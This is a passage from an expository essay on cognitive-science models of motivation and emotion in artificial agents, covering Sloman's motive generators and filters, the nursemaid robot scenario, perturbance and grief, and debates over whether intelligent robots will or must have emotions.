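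The four-step design effectively answers the claim that motivation must rest on reward, because a single workable counterexample refutes that claim. The design is not evidence of how human motives arise, since those might still all rest on reward.

### Calling every motive a reward

The best reply for a defender of reward is that the robot behaves as if it had a reward, even though nobody wrote one into it. A function can assign 1 to whatever the robot does in a given situation, after a given history, and 0 to everything else it could have done. The robot maximises this function at every moment. Such a function exists for any generator, and even for the man with the free evening. No single number for swimming could fit his choices, but a function that also depends on the alternative can assign swimming 1 when the alternative is dinner and 0 when it is the report.

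A description of this kind is sometimes very informative. The Fungus-Eater's reward is simply the amount of uranium it collects, but together with the conditions on Taros, it determines when the robot should eat, even on terrain it has never crossed. A reward function also lets an engineer compare different designs on a common scale and train a learning program, which can adjust its behaviour to raise its score.

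The idea of a motive generator can naturally turn into one of maximising, as a formal model by Luck and d'Inverno shows. Their agent has motivations, such as hunger or curiosity, each with a numerical strength that may rise and fall. It also keeps a repository of known goals. A function takes the agent's motivations, its current goals and a possible set of new goals, and returns a number for the effect of satisfying the new set. The agent adopts the set with the highest number. Suppose that eating scores 7, looking behind a door scores 3, and doing both scores 5 because exploring would delay the meal. The agent adopts only the goal of eating. It drops goals by a similar calculation, removing the set whose loss would benefit it most.

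The model gives a designer a precise account of when goals appear and disappear, and it can handle goals that interfere with one another. But it specifies only the function's inputs and outputs. Each designer must work out how the function arrives at 7 or 3, which would be most of what a generator does. The agent also retrieves its goals from an existing repository, whereas the robot with the ball can come to want any arrangement of objects it sees, including ones its designer never thought of.

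A more serious problem with the universal redescription is that nothing could count against it. A stone in a field, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying still. If "reward" applies to the stone, we learn nothing about people from the claim that all human motives rest on reward.

A defender can avoid this by naming a definite reward, but a definite reward may make false predictions. A robot that was after points, and got one each time it returned the ball to the mat, would have a reason to knock the ball off and fetch it again. If it got a point for every minute the ball stayed on the mat, it would have a reason to shut the cat out of the room. The robot in the example does neither, because its planner only receives the sentence about the ball. Both reward functions fit what it did at one o'clock but are wrong about what it would do next. The function that merely records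 its behaviour is never wrong, but one can't write it out for a new situation without first finding out from the mechanism what the robot will do.

The two kinds of design also respond differently to interference. An agent that compares expected rewards will leave the ball under the chair once it learns that returning the ball brings no reward and wastes its battery. The copying robot will fetch the ball anyway, unless someone removes the sentence from its store of desires. An investigator can therefore determine whether an agent works by reward by changing its parts or the information they receive.

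Some defenders of reward do describe the parts involved. The online essay *Social drives 1* holds that people have innate drives, probably dozens of them, in circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce positive or negative reward. On this account, a desire is a learned concept that has come to seem good because it was active just before a reward. For example, a child who enjoys a first taste of honey will want honey afterwards. This theory specifies where desires come from and could turn out to be false, so it is much stronger than the claim that people behave as if something rewarded them.

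The view that every desire is learned from reward conflicts with Sloman's picture in a way that could be investigated. If that view is right, a young animal with no relevant experience should not want to handle a strange object until something similar has proved rewarding. If the animal has a motive generator of the kind Sloman describes, it can want to handle the object before any such reward. The evidence would be hard to interpret, because handling the object might be rewarding from the first touch, and strange objects usually resemble familiar ones in some way. The animal's behaviour alone may not settle which account is right, in which case an investigator would have to trace the circuits that produced the wish.

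## Choosing which motive gets attention

A young animal that wants to handle a strange object probably also wants food and safety. An agent with many motives can think carefully about only a few at a time, so it needs a way to choose which ones to consider without much thought.

### Monitors and the central administrator

In Sloman's 1978 design, monitors such as the process that connects a mailbox with an unposted letter do the first part of this work. General-purpose monitors constantly run simple tests likely to be useful in many situations, such as checking whether anything is moving or whether someone has called the agent's name. An artificial retina might consist of many small regions, each with a monitor that reports any change in brightness or colour. Other monitors could watch these and report when a region that has been changing steadily stops changing.

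Special-purpose monitors can be much more complex, and the agent sets one up only when it has a particular reason to. Someone who is about to meet a difficult colleague watches for signs of danger in the colleague's behaviour. Someone simplifying an equation watches for division by zero, which is hard to spot when the zero looks like this:

a² + (a + b)(b − a) − b²

The product in the middle equals b² − a², so everything cancels, but a test as simple as the ones in the retina would never detect that.

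A monitor's report prompts the agent to look more closely, but the agent may ignore it. Sloman expected agents to ignore general-purpose monitors more often than special ones, because general-purpose monitors "will always be crying 'wolf'", whereas an agent sets up a special monitor only for something that matters to it. He also thought it would be a mistake to run every available test on everything. Few people reading the word "letters" notice that it begins with "let", and an agent that noticed all such things would then have trouble finding anything useful among its observations.

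A central administrator does the second part of the work. From time to time it surveys the motivational store and the record of current activities, and selects some unfulfilled purposes for planning and action. It considers the chances of success, the opportunities and whatever else the agent is doing. If two purposes conflict, it may be unable to choose until it has invented a compromise. It can also interrupt, change or end activities, although it may be able to stop very well-practised ones at only a few points. In a paragraph added in 1986, Sloman noted that the control of breathing and posture can largely run without it. The administrator handles needs that require incompatible actions, or actions that benefit from coordination.

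If the monitors send every report to the administrator, it will spend its time reading them, but if it only surveys the motives at intervals, an emergency may go unnoticed until the next survey.

### A nursery of robots

Sloman invented a setting in 1986 that shows this difficulty clearly, and Beaudoin and Sloman worked it out in detail in 1991 as a test for their design. A machine called the nursemaid has to keep as many robot babies as possible safe and well. It can't move from its place outside the nursery, so it depends on simpler robots called nannies to report problems and carry babies about. The nannies can see through the fences between play areas but not through the walls, and they can't communicate with one another.

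The babies can fall into the ditches around the nursery, run out of battery power, become ill or injure one another. Overcrowding turns some of them into "thugs", which keep hitting other babies until they have spent time alone. Injured babies recover in an infirmary if a nanny is present, but recovery slows when it has more than three patients. The nannies have batteries too, and carrying a baby drains them faster.

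When a nanny detects a problem, it sends a signal that describes the problem and has a numerical strength set by simple rules. For a baby near a ditch, the strength is inversely proportional to the baby's distance from the edge. For a thug, it depends on how many babies are in the same area, and for a dead robot it is always the same high number. The nursemaid also sends itself signals about problems that no nanny can detect, such as a baby that has vanished from all their reports.

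Beaudoin and Sloman argued that the nursemaid has many independent motives, because its disposition to look after each baby is a separate source of goals. A designer would build in all these dispositions for one purpose, the welfare of as many babies as possible, but the nursemaid need not derive its concern for a particular baby from that purpose.

### Insistence and the filter

Insistence is a motive's power to attract attention, an idea from a 1987 paper by Sloman. It is based on the strength of the signal that produces the motive. As Beaudoin and Sloman summarise it, the agent computes insistence very quickly, as a rough measure of importance and urgency. A filter then blocks motives whose insistence falls below a threshold. This threshold varies, rising while the agent is busy with something important and urgent, whereas the surveyor's thirst always interrupted at 60.

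The calculation has to be quick because the filter is there to protect the agent's limited capacity for assessing and planning. An agent that thought hard about each motive to find out whether it deserved hard thought would use up the capacity the filter is meant to protect. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, conclude that insistence must come from rough rules that involve no deliberation, and that a perfect filter is therefore impossible. Such rules are bound to let in some trivial motives and shut out some vital ones.

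A goal's insistence may not match the importance and urgency it is supposed to measure. Importance is how much a goal matters, either for itself or as a means to something else. A step towards a very important goal may have little importance if there are other ways to reach that goal. Urgency concerns time, and Beaudoin and Sloman divided it into terminal and gradual urgency. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes, because after that it is too late. A student who loses five points for each day an essay is late faces gradual urgency, because each day makes the result worse without making it worthless. Urgency can also rise and fall, as the urgency of planting seeds does with the seasons.

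Beaudoin later also separated insistence from intensity, which is how strongly a motive drives behaviour. A tune that someone can't get out of their head is insistent, but it may have no importance, urgency or intensity. Addictions involve motives that are both insistent and intense. Important motives often lack insistence. Making a will is important, and for some people urgent, yet the thought of it may hardly ever come up.

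People seem to protect the goals they have chosen. In their review *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that sticking to a goal saves mental effort, shields the goal from interference and keeps people going when no reward is in sight. A rising filter would provide the first two benefits, but they don't show that the brain uses a threshold. It could protect a goal in other ways, for instance by making the alternatives seem less attractive.

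### A useful rejection and a harmful one

The same filter setting can both help and hurt, as an example with invented numbers shows. When the nursemaid has little to do, its filter is set at 30. It then learns that six babies will arrive in twelve minutes. The arrival area is nearly full, and planning where to move the babies already there will take ten minutes, so the filter rises to 70. Each signal that gets through takes two minutes away from planning. Three signals arrive while the nursemaid is planning.

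| Signal | Rule for insistence | Insistence | Filter at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baby is old enough to leave the nursery | age in months × 2 (here 20 months) | 40 | keeps it out |
| A thug has wandered into the infirmary, where one baby is recovering | babies in the area × 25 (here 2) | 50 | keeps it out |
| A baby is 2 metres from a ditch | 180 ÷ distance in metres | 90 | lets it through |

The nursemaid sends a nanny to the ditch and finishes its plan after twelve minutes, just as the new babies arrive. If the filter had stayed at 30, all three signals would have got through, and the nursemaid would have finished the plan four minutes late. Blocking the first signal was useful because the grown baby could easily wait.

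Keeping out the second signal was a disaster, because the baby in the infirmary could survive only one more injury and the thug hit it. The signal was weak because the rule counts babies without considering their condition. Nothing else made up for this, since in Beaudoin and Sloman's scheme the nannies report an injured baby only if it is outside the infirmary.

A filter at 45 would have let this signal in and delayed the plan by two minutes, a delay worth accepting to save the patient's life. But it would also let in every report of a thug with one healthy companion, and most of those can wait. The designer could make the rule count injuries too, but the next accident might depend on how fast the thug was moving, or on whether the nearest nanny was already busy. Each addition makes the rule slower, until computing a motive's insistence takes as long as assessing it properly.

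Beaudoin and colleagues point out that a filter could have different rules for different objects and situations, instead of comparing a single number with a single threshold. Parents may learn to see certain situations as dangerous to their child, and such a threat might then pass the filter no matter what the parent is doing. A rule that always let in signals about the infirmary would have saved the patient, if somebody had thought of it beforehand or the nursemaid had learned it from an earlier death.

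### From attention to action

A motive that gets past the filter may still not lead to action. The agent has to assess it, decide whether to adopt it, and find a plan. The assessment covers importance, urgency, the effort required, and opportunity. Beaudoin and Sloman use "opportunity" to mean a situation that makes a goal easier to achieve, such as passing a shop that sells stamps. They contrasted this kind of assessment with the programming language Prolog, which processes goals in the order it finds them and has no built-in way to reject one as too much trouble.

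They also wrote out a short scenario in which the babies have letters for names (I and C are Ivy and Carl here). The nursemaid learns that one area holds more than three babies, enough that they may turn violent, and that Ivy's battery is low. It deals with the crowding first, by having a nanny move a baby next door. It has just started on Ivy when it realises that it can't see Carl. Because Carl is one of the older babies, the signal is strong, and the nursemaid breaks off from helping Ivy. It asks all the nannies what they can see and arranges to send out a search later if Carl is still missing.

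The nursemaid then returns to Ivy. The recharging point is in another area, which one more baby would overcrowd, so the nursemaid tells one nanny to bring Ivy in and another to take a baby out. It still has no news of Carl, so it sends a nanny to the only section it hasn't checked. By now the nursemaid has postponed the motive to recharge Ivy, set it aside for a more urgent one, and finally acted on it. Abe's battery is also low, but the nursemaid has been too busy to deal with it.

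Thinking takes time that the babies may not have, so the nursemaid must also decide what to think about next. Beaudoin and Sloman called this deliberation scheduling. If a baby is at the edge of a ditch, the nursemaid should not estimate how long a rescue would take to plan, because that time is better spent planning it. The scheduler therefore has to run alongside the assessment and act on its early results.

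Planning needs to be just as flexible. The nursemaid should be able to stop planning early and still have a usable result, even if it is only an order that sends a nanny in the right direction. Beaudoin and Sloman took this idea from the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who in 1988 described "anytime algorithms", procedures that can return an answer whenever someone stops them and a better one if they run longer. When the nursemaid suspends a plan, it should record how far it got so that it does not have to start again. Before resuming, it has to check that the plan still makes sense, since a baby that was near a ditch may have wandered off. It must also remember which motives it has already dealt with or rejected, because several nannies may report the same problem.

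The proposal led to Beaudoin's 1994 doctoral thesis, and the Birmingham group came to describe such agents in layers. In Beaudoin and colleagues' version, fast reactive processes produce motives and set their insistence. Management processes assess the motives, plan and decide. Above them, meta-management processes monitor management and try to control it, for instance by putting off a goal until later. Sloman has since noted that the group later used the term meta-management for decisions about how to process new motives, which his 1978 design left to the administrator. In the nursery, such a process might detect that the nursemaid has switched between Ivy and Carl six times without finishing with either, and make it finish with one first.

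### When a motive won't stay away

An agent can decide through meta-management to postpone a motive, but it can't simply make the motive less insistent, because reactive processes set insistence automatically. The motive may therefore return a moment later. In 1992 Beaudoin coined the word "perturbance" for a state in which insistent motives keep drawing attention even though the agent has tried to set them aside. *Perturbance*, a set of conference slides by Beaudoin, Hudlicka and Hyniewska (2017), illustrates this state with an exchange from Shakespeare. Benvolio advises Romeo to forget to think of the woman he loves, and Romeo replies, "teach me how I should forget to think!"

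Beaudoin and colleagues liken perturbance to thrashing, which happens when a computer has too many tasks for its capacity and can hardly get any of them done. Computers aren't designed to thrash, and perturbance could likewise arise without being designed, from the way the motive generators, insistence rules and filter that a designer put in work together. In perturbance the agent can't keep a motive out, unlike in the example, where the filter kept out a motive that mattered.

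Perturbance is a tendency, so it can persist while nothing is interrupting the agent. A person in love who is escaping a fire may think only of the fire and still be in this state. A motive can also affect thinking without stopping it, by taking up part of the agent's capacity or by making thinking slower or more careful, so perturbance is a broader concept than Simon's interrupt. Accordingly, while the 1996 paper on grief described a loss of control over attention, the 2017 slides describe a loss of control over executive functions, psychologists' term for abilities such as planning and deciding.

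### Grief

In that 1996 paper, Wright and colleagues used their architecture to analyse grief. People who live with someone for years acquire many motive generators, plans, habits and expectations concerning that person. The paper calls this an attachment structure. The structure remains after news of the death and keeps producing insistent motives about someone who is no longer there. Wright and colleagues described grief as often being "an extended process of cognitive reorganization" in which these motives repeatedly and painfully take over the mourner's thinking.

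A simpler version of this problem can occur in the nursery. The strength of the nursemaid's signal about a missing baby depends partly on how long the nursemaid has gone without news of it. Suppose a baby dies and the nursemaid records the death, but the process that checks for missing babies uses a separate list that still includes the baby's name. The signals will grow stronger, and the nursemaid will have to reject each one. A programmer could fix this by deleting the name from the list, but no single deletion would remove the mourner's attachment.

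In *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin compares mourning with moving to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. The driver learns the new rule in a second, but habits of looking, expecting and steering take much longer to change. Similarly, a mourner may know that the person has died but still be disposed to turn to them. Thinking over what one might have done differently prolongs mourning. Beaudoin also suggests that these motives may have evolved when separations were often temporary, so it was useful to keep searching.

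This is a plausible explanation of how grief can take over someone's mind against their will. Wright and colleagues presented their architecture as an early step towards a better one, and did not claim that the human mind has it. Their analysis shows only that a system with these parts could behave like a mourner.

In a published commentary, which Beaudoin quotes at length in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of AI, praised the paper for explaining in "relatively clear, and potentially testable" terms how grief is possible. She expected many critics to object that it deliberately leaves out consciousness, which they would consider crucial to emotion. Boden thought the omission defensible because nobody yet understood consciousness well enough, and because the bereaved people quoted in the paper often described their grief by what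 it did to their thoughts. Another response, the *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, objected that information processing is too narrow a basis for understanding human emotions, and narrower than an approach based on motives. That objection has less force against this design than against most information-processing psychology, since most of the design's parts deal with motives.

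It is harder to explain why grief hurts. The 1996 definition of grief includes the unpleasantness but doesn't derive it from the architecture. Beaudoin and colleagues also apply perturbance to limerence, the psychologist Dorothy Tennov's 1979 name for the obsessive early phase of romantic love, when someone can't stop thinking about one person. They propose that an attachment structure is built in limerence and taken apart in grief. That distinguishes the two processes, but it doesn't explain why thoughts of the same person bring joy in one and misery in the other.

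### What became of the concept

Sloman later preferred to call perturbance "tertiary emotion" and made it one of three classes of emotion. Beaudoin strongly disagrees in *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*. Many researchers count only brief episodes as emotions, while grief and limerence can last for months, so the new label leads to arguments about what counts as an emotion, even though the mechanism is the same under either name.

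Neither name caught on. According to the 2017 slides, researchers had virtually ignored the concept since 2010, and how an agent manages insistence was still an open question. Psychologists had meanwhile collected much evidence on "repetitive thought", which covers worry, rumination and planning, among other things. Beaudoin and colleagues objected that this category puts useful reflection together with fruitless brooding. They argued that separating the two requires a theory of what produces a recurring thought and what acts to stop it.

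Their most practical use of the concept concerns sleep. Beaudoin's theory is that insistent motives signal the brain to stay awake. They are especially hard to put off in bed, where there is little else to attend to and tiredness weakens control. He used this theory in 2014 to develop the cognitive shuffle, a technique in which a person deliberately imagines a series of unrelated scenes. The scenes should leave less attention for insistent motives. They also resemble the drifting images that people have as they fall asleep, which Beaudoin supposes encourage sleep themselves.

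Beaudoin and three co-authors presented this reasoning again in 2016, but in 2020 Beaudoin and colleagues still left open whether thorough experiments would support the technique. Even a clear success would be weak evidence about perturbance, because the images might bring on sleep without affecting motives. A more revealing experiment would compare people kept awake by worries with people kept awake by something else, such as jet lag. If the technique works partly by keeping insistent motives out of attention, it should help the worriers more.

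## The 1981 argument that intelligent robots will have emotions

If Beaudoin is right about worry and sleep, a worrier's sleeplessness is a side effect of parts of the mind that do other jobs. In 1981, Sloman and Croucher made a similar claim about emotions in general and applied it to machines.

Sloman and Croucher wrote in their abstract that the real or imagined fulfilment or violation of a motive can disturb the processes that other motives produce. Sloman explained the reasoning in two later accounts, which the steps below follow. The first was an online post headed *Emotions* (Sloman 1990), a reply to a researcher who had suggested that emotions might emerge from whatever a system must do to survive. In the second, from 2004, he restated the argument to correct what he considered a common misreading.

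### From many motives to emotional states

1. An intelligent robot has many motives, and their sources change often.
2. It has limited resources, such as time and capacity for thought.
3. It lives in a complicated world that changes quickly and often unpredictably.
4. It therefore needs mechanisms that detect urgent needs while it is busy with something else, and that can interrupt or alter what it is doing.
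5. These mechanisms have to be fast, so they rely on simple tests and make mistakes.
6. They can therefore disturb processes that serve other motives, sometimes at a bad moment.
7. Some disturbances of this kind are emotional states.

The conclusion is that such a robot is capable of emotional states.

The argument leaves out the many machines that have few motives or unchanging surroundings. A robot that welds car doors, for example, has one job, and the factory keeps its surroundings the same. But the argument may need less variety of motive than Sloman assumed. Although Toda's Fungus-Eater has only one final goal, it would have to interrupt a long mining job if its energy ran low. Several goals that compete for the robot's time are enough, even if they all serve the same end.

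Faster computers would ease the limits on a robot's thinking, but other limits would remain. A nanny robot can't carry two babies in opposite directions at once or respond to a fall before it receives information about the fall.

The changing world plays an odd role in the argument. In the 1990 post, Sloman wrote that an almost disembodied intelligence could have the excited anticipation of a deep mathematical discovery, and sorrowful disappointment when the attempt failed, provided only that it had the right architecture. Mathematics doesn't change while someone is working on it, so it is unclear why this intelligence would need fast interrupts. Perhaps evolution or a designer would include these mechanisms because the world is dangerous, and once in place they can also operate when there is no danger.

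A designer could avoid interruptions by giving urgent needs their own machinery, but this works only when the response uses nothing that the main task needs. A walking robot might have a separate controller that corrects a stumble while the planner keeps working. If a robot serving tea has to let go of the tray to grab a railing, however, it has to stop serving.

Sloman described the interrupting process as often "fast and therefore relatively stupid." A fast test can still be accurate, as when a sensor measures a battery's charge. But a fast test can't reliably determine whether charging the battery matters more than the robot's current task, because that depends on all the robot's other goals. An accurate reading can therefore interrupt the robot at the wrong time.

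The argument's weakest step is from disturbance to emotion. A doorbell can interrupt a cook without upsetting anyone, just as the turning drum interrupted EPAM. In 2004 Sloman described "alarms," components that receive information from many parts of the mind and can very quickly reorganise all of it. That description excludes the doorbell, which changes only what the cook does next, but it still includes a computer that shuts down all its programs when it overheats, which few people would call frightened.

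### Taking anger apart

More of what an emotion involves comes out in a particular case. In a made-up example, Marta is marking exams that are due tomorrow when she hears that her colleague Paul has told the head of department that he designed her course. She is soon furious. With the ingredients that Sloman and Croucher listed, and the later idea of insistence, her anger divides into four parts:

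- beliefs: Paul said it, it was false, and he knew it was false
- a thwarted motive: she wanted credit for her work
- a new motive: she wants Paul to admit what he did, or to suffer for it
- intrusion on attention: she keeps composing speeches to Paul, and has just marked the same exam twice

Marta's state would be different if any one of these parts were missing. If the head had misread a timetable, Marta might be annoyed, but she would have no reason to be angry with Paul. If she didn't care who got the credit, she could know about the lie and remain calm. If she wanted nothing from Paul and only felt the loss, her friends would call her hurt. And if she decided to complain on Monday and didn't think about it again until then, she would have a grievance without being in an emotional state about it.

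The new motive need not be a means to the old one, since making Paul suffer won't get Marta her credit. A motive generator could directly produce the wish to make him suffer, as it does when a child's crying makes someone want to comfort the child.

An emotion can last without constantly intruding on thought. Sloman counts jealousy and vengefulness among the long-term emotions, which consist largely of dispositions and show themselves only when something sets them off or other concerns subside. Marta could therefore be angry with Paul for years while mostly thinking about other things, as long as a mention of his name could still start the speeches again.

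She is also just as angry if Paul never said it, until she finds out. Even then, the speeches may continue for a while, because the fast mechanisms that produce them may settle more slowly than her opinion of Paul changes.

Marta may not notice that she is angry. In Sloman's account, feeling an emotion requires additional mechanisms with which the mind monitors itself, and the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would require a body like ours or a simulation of one. None of the four parts of anger has to be painful, although Aristotle defined anger as a desire for revenge accompanied by pain. A robot with all four parts would be as preoccupied with Paul as Marta is, but that doesn't settle whether it would feel anything.

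A robot could also meet every condition in the numbered argument and be unable to get angry with anyone. To be angry with someone, it has to represent that person as having known what they were doing and having been able to do otherwise, and fast interrupts don't enable it to do this. *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) makes a similar point about newborn babies, who may be unable to feel humiliated when people laugh at their expressions because they may lack the architecture that humiliation requires. The general argument therefore implies that a robot will have some emotional states, but which ones it has depends on the rest of its design.

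In the same paper, Sloman contrasted this approach with programs that have a variable called "angry." One rule turns the variable on under certain conditions, and another makes the program behave angrily while it is on. He called such models shallow because the relationship between input and output is so simple. He had no objection to using them for teaching or entertainment, and to teach students programming he had written one in which simulated robots can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy. A programmer could delete the variable and leave the rest of such a program much as it was. Deleting Marta's anger would mean changing what she believes about Paul, what she wants or how easily she can be interrupted, all of which she needs for other purposes.

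### Possible, likely or necessary

People often fail to distinguish whether intelligent robots could have emotions, whether they will, and whether they need them. The same distinctions apply to a knife. A knife that can slice meat can also cut a finger, and over years in a busy kitchen it probably will, but nobody needs cut fingers in order to slice meat.

According to Sloman in 2004, he and Croucher had argued that the mechanisms intelligent robots need would "inevitably produce the possibility of emotional states." He also held that a single example is enough to show that something can happen. Observations in 1919, for instance, showed that the sun can deflect light from a star. Similarly, one angry robot would prove that robots can be angry, provided that people agreed on how to describe it.

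The word "inevitably" makes the 1981 claim apply to every robot with the required mechanisms, so one angry robot can't establish it. The claim would be false if even one robot could manage many motives in a fast-changing world without being able to get into any emotional state.

The title, *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*, sounds like a forecast, and a forecast needs some estimate of how often the disturbances happen. Suppose that each urgent event has one chance in a thousand of throwing a robot into an emotional state, independently of the others. The chance of at least one emotional episode in *n* events is then

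1 − 0.999ⁿ

The probability that the robot has had at least one emotion is about 63% after 1,000 events and over 99% after 5,000. On these assumptions, a robot that goes through thousands of events will almost certainly have an emotion at some point.

But the figure of one in a thousand need not stay fixed. Simon thought that practice makes interruptions rarer, and a designer can look for ways to make them less disruptive. Engineers might also choose not to build robots of this kind, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy thought they should leave human-like emotions out. The paper's title claims more than its argument supports, and "Why Some Robots Will Be Capable of Emotions" would have been more accurate.

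Other writers took the paper to make an even stronger claim. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, a chapter about a program based on the psychologist Nico Frijda's theory, cites Sloman and Croucher among theorists who hold that a machine with needs to meet, constant obstacles and little strength or information could not survive without emotions. Sloman rejected this reading. A mechanism required for intelligence may produce emotional states as a side effect, but it doesn't follow that intelligence requires those states.

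The misreading is understandable, because if every robot with the required mechanisms is capable of emotion, then no robot can have this sort of intelligence without that capability, just as any knife sharp enough to cut meat can also cut a finger. Designers of such robots would then have to accept emotion, whether or not it benefits the robots.

Sloman suspected that some people who say intelligence needs emotion use "emotion" to mean any goal or preference. In that sense the claim is true but trivial, because an agent without preferences has no basis for choosing anything. He thought it a mistake to class a general preference for saving effort with fear of a stampeding herd. He considered the claim false if "emotion" means states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, because such states can get in the way of sensible decisions.

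This last reason is too weak, since people need an immune system even though it can make them ill. To show that intelligence does not require emotional episodes, someone would have to find or build an agent that copes equally well without them. But Sloman's point about side effects is sound, and it shows that the 1981 argument does not support the claim that robots need emotions.

### Damasio's inference from brain damage

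The best-known argument that intelligence requires emotion comes from neurology. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, Antonio Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage whose emotional reactions and practical judgement had both suffered. As Sloman summarised the reasoning, the damage impairs both intelligence and emotional capabilities, so intelligence requires emotions. He called the flaw obvious, because both capabilities could depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other, just as a kitchen light and a radio can go off together when a fuse blows.

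The objection defeats the inference in that form, but Damasio also proposed that bodily reactions learned from past experience mark some options as bad before a person reasons about them. Evidence that people rely on these reactions would be stronger support than the fact that two abilities fail together.

Experiments on healthy people also avoid the problem that a brain injury may impair emotion and thinking separately. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck point out in an IBM research report, *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002), that psychologists can change a person's emotional state and then see how well the person performs a mental task. Such experiments have found effects on memory, perception and attention, which are good evidence that emotions influence thinking. But coffee also affects attention, and people can think without it, so these effects don't show that thinking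 requires emotions.

### Emotions as signals

Oatley and Johnson-Laird grouped their theory with Simon's and Sloman and Croucher's because all three trace emotions to conflicts and interruptions among goals. But Oatley and Johnson-Laird thought emotions serve a function and are not just side effects.

They pictured the mind as a collection of partly independent processors, each with its own goal, that send one another two kinds of signal. Some signals have a structure that carries meaning, such as a description of the surroundings or the name of a procedure to run. Others have no content, but spread through the whole system and put it into one of a few modes, activating some processors and switching others off. Similarly, a school fire bell carries no information about where the fire is, but it gets everybody moving without the head teacher having to instruct each class.

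These simpler signals go out at what Oatley and Johnson-Laird call junctures, typically when a person's evaluation, conscious or not, of how well a plan is going changes. They proposed five basic emotions, each with its own juncture.

| Emotion | Juncture | What the person is then disposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Steps in the plan are succeeding | Continue, with changes where necessary |
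| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or an active goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the person's safety | Stop and watch carefully, or escape |
| Anger | Something frustrates an active plan | Try harder, or attack |
| Disgust | Something tastes wrong | Reject it, or withdraw |

On this theory, Marta's anger has fewer essential parts. The basic mode requires only a frustrated plan, so a person can be angry at a jammed drawer and may well open it by pulling harder. Marta's beliefs about Paul then turn the basic mode into a more complex emotion, such as vengefulness. The mode can also start before the person understands it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe a speaker who leans forward and talks loudly but doesn't feel angry until asked why he or she is angry.

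An emotional mode is a compromise between fixed responses and careful planning. An insect's fixed response is fast but ties one cue to one action, while careful planning is flexible but slow and prone to mistakes. An emotional mode narrows the options to a few, such as freezing or fleeing, and leaves some room for choice. Oatley and Johnson-Laird thought that a car-assembly robot would fail disastrously in surroundings it wasn't designed for, whereas a mammal would enter an emotional state and might still find something that worked.

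Their example of computer programming fits this less well. An experienced programmer treats an error as a local difficulty, fixes it and stays happily absorbed. A small difficulty makes a beginner doubt the whole plan. He stares at a machine that is waiting for input and wonders whether the next keystroke will make things worse, whether other people will think him stupid, and whether learning the system is worth the effort. His distress may make him stop and reconsider, which could be useful, but it doesn't help him find the right key.

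As evidence for the basic modes, Oatley and Johnson-Laird cited studies in which people from different cultures recognised the same facial expressions, and a 1983 experiment in which several basic emotions produced distinguishable bodily changes. These findings support the idea that the modes are distinct, but they are much weaker evidence about what the modes are for, since a mode that was only a side effect could also have its own facial expression and bodily changes.

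Sloman could accept much of this theory. His alarms are also fast, can also reorganise the whole system, and exist because an agent needs them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "emotion" should refer to the useful signal or to the disturbance it can cause. The rest of the dispute is about the signal's lasting effects. Oatley and Johnson-Laird think one function of the mode is to keep someone wary after a fright. If the wariness is instead a by-product, it may persist only because the alarm is slow to reset.

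Both accounts could be true at different stages of evolution. Oatley and Johnson-Laird point out that evolution can give a side effect a function. Biochemical systems tend to oscillate because of delays in their controls, and living things came to use these oscillations to keep track of day and night. Emotions might have begun as disturbances and acquired their uses later. A newly built robot would have no such history, so its emotions might be useless even if ours are useful.

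### Emotion as a component

Alvarado and colleagues admired much of Sloman's architecture but thought it incomplete, and perhaps unworkable, without a mechanism whose function is to produce emotional states. They gave it four roles: coordinating activity across the levels of the mind, allowing flexible responses to new situations, building meaning from experience, and acquiring and acting on learned goals. Their main argument was that without such a mechanism, a designer has to anticipate every trigger and conflict and specify a response to each.

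They took Sloman to hold that an emotion, as a by-product, has no direct causal role in thinking or behaviour, but a by-product theory doesn't imply this. Thrashing is also a by-product, yet it slows a computer down, and Marta's anger made her mark an exam twice. Sloman's view requires only that no component has the function of making her angry.

They also questioned Sloman's idea that some emotions involve no bodily change, noting that even guilt comes with stress responses. Even if every human emotion involves bodily change, a machine's might not, so the objection doesn't rule out his disappointed mathematician.

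Alvarado and colleagues' better evidence comes from experiments showing that positive feelings can improve learning and problem-solving. They argued that alarms and conflicts over resources don't explain this well. Simon's theory didn't explain pleasure well either. A full account of human emotion probably needs something besides interruption, although a good mood could help with a problem without having its own component.

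The IBM researchers proposed such a component for Joshua Blue, a system meant to learn from experience much as a child does. Its knowledge is a network of linked concepts, and activation, which the researchers call interest, flows along the links. Every concept has a valence, a value from negative to positive. The system also has an overall valence, which acts as its mood, and interest flows most easily to concepts that match that mood.

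Suppose Joshua has played happily with a ball in a park, and a dog has knocked Joshua over there. When Joshua is in a good mood, thinking of the park will tend to bring the ball to mind, and in a bad mood, the dog. People show a similar bias in what they remember. A second quantity, arousal, controls how widely interest spreads. High arousal narrows attention and makes matters more urgent. Joshua starts with only two motives, to eliminate pain and to seek pleasure, and it stores the feelings that events produce, together with the behaviour that led to them. It can then pursue those feelings as goals, so the designer doesn't have to specify each goal in advance.

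This is a reasonable design for a system that has to learn what matters. Alvarado and colleagues granted that Sloman was right to ask what emotion would add to a logic-based system, where the designer has already specified the triggers and responses. They also expected the more complex emotions in his classification to emerge from Joshua's experience. They built in valence and arousal but not jealousy or grief, so their view of the more complex emotions is close to his.

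Alvarado and colleagues described what they expected Joshua to do but did not compare it with a version that lacked the emotional mechanism. An obvious test would be to give both versions the same experiences, with valence switched off in one, and see which learned to cope with a new situation. If only the version with valence succeeded, that would be good evidence that a learning system needs some way of marking things as good or bad. Alvarado and colleagues, who thought defining emotion was much less important than knowing the research, would attribute this success to emotion. Sloman could accept the same result but say it showed only that Joshua needed preferences.

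## What programs with motives and emotions did

Long before Joshua Blue, other researchers had built and run programs based on interruption and competing motives. One of the earliest applied Simon's idea of an interrupt to a trip to the airport.

### A flat tyre

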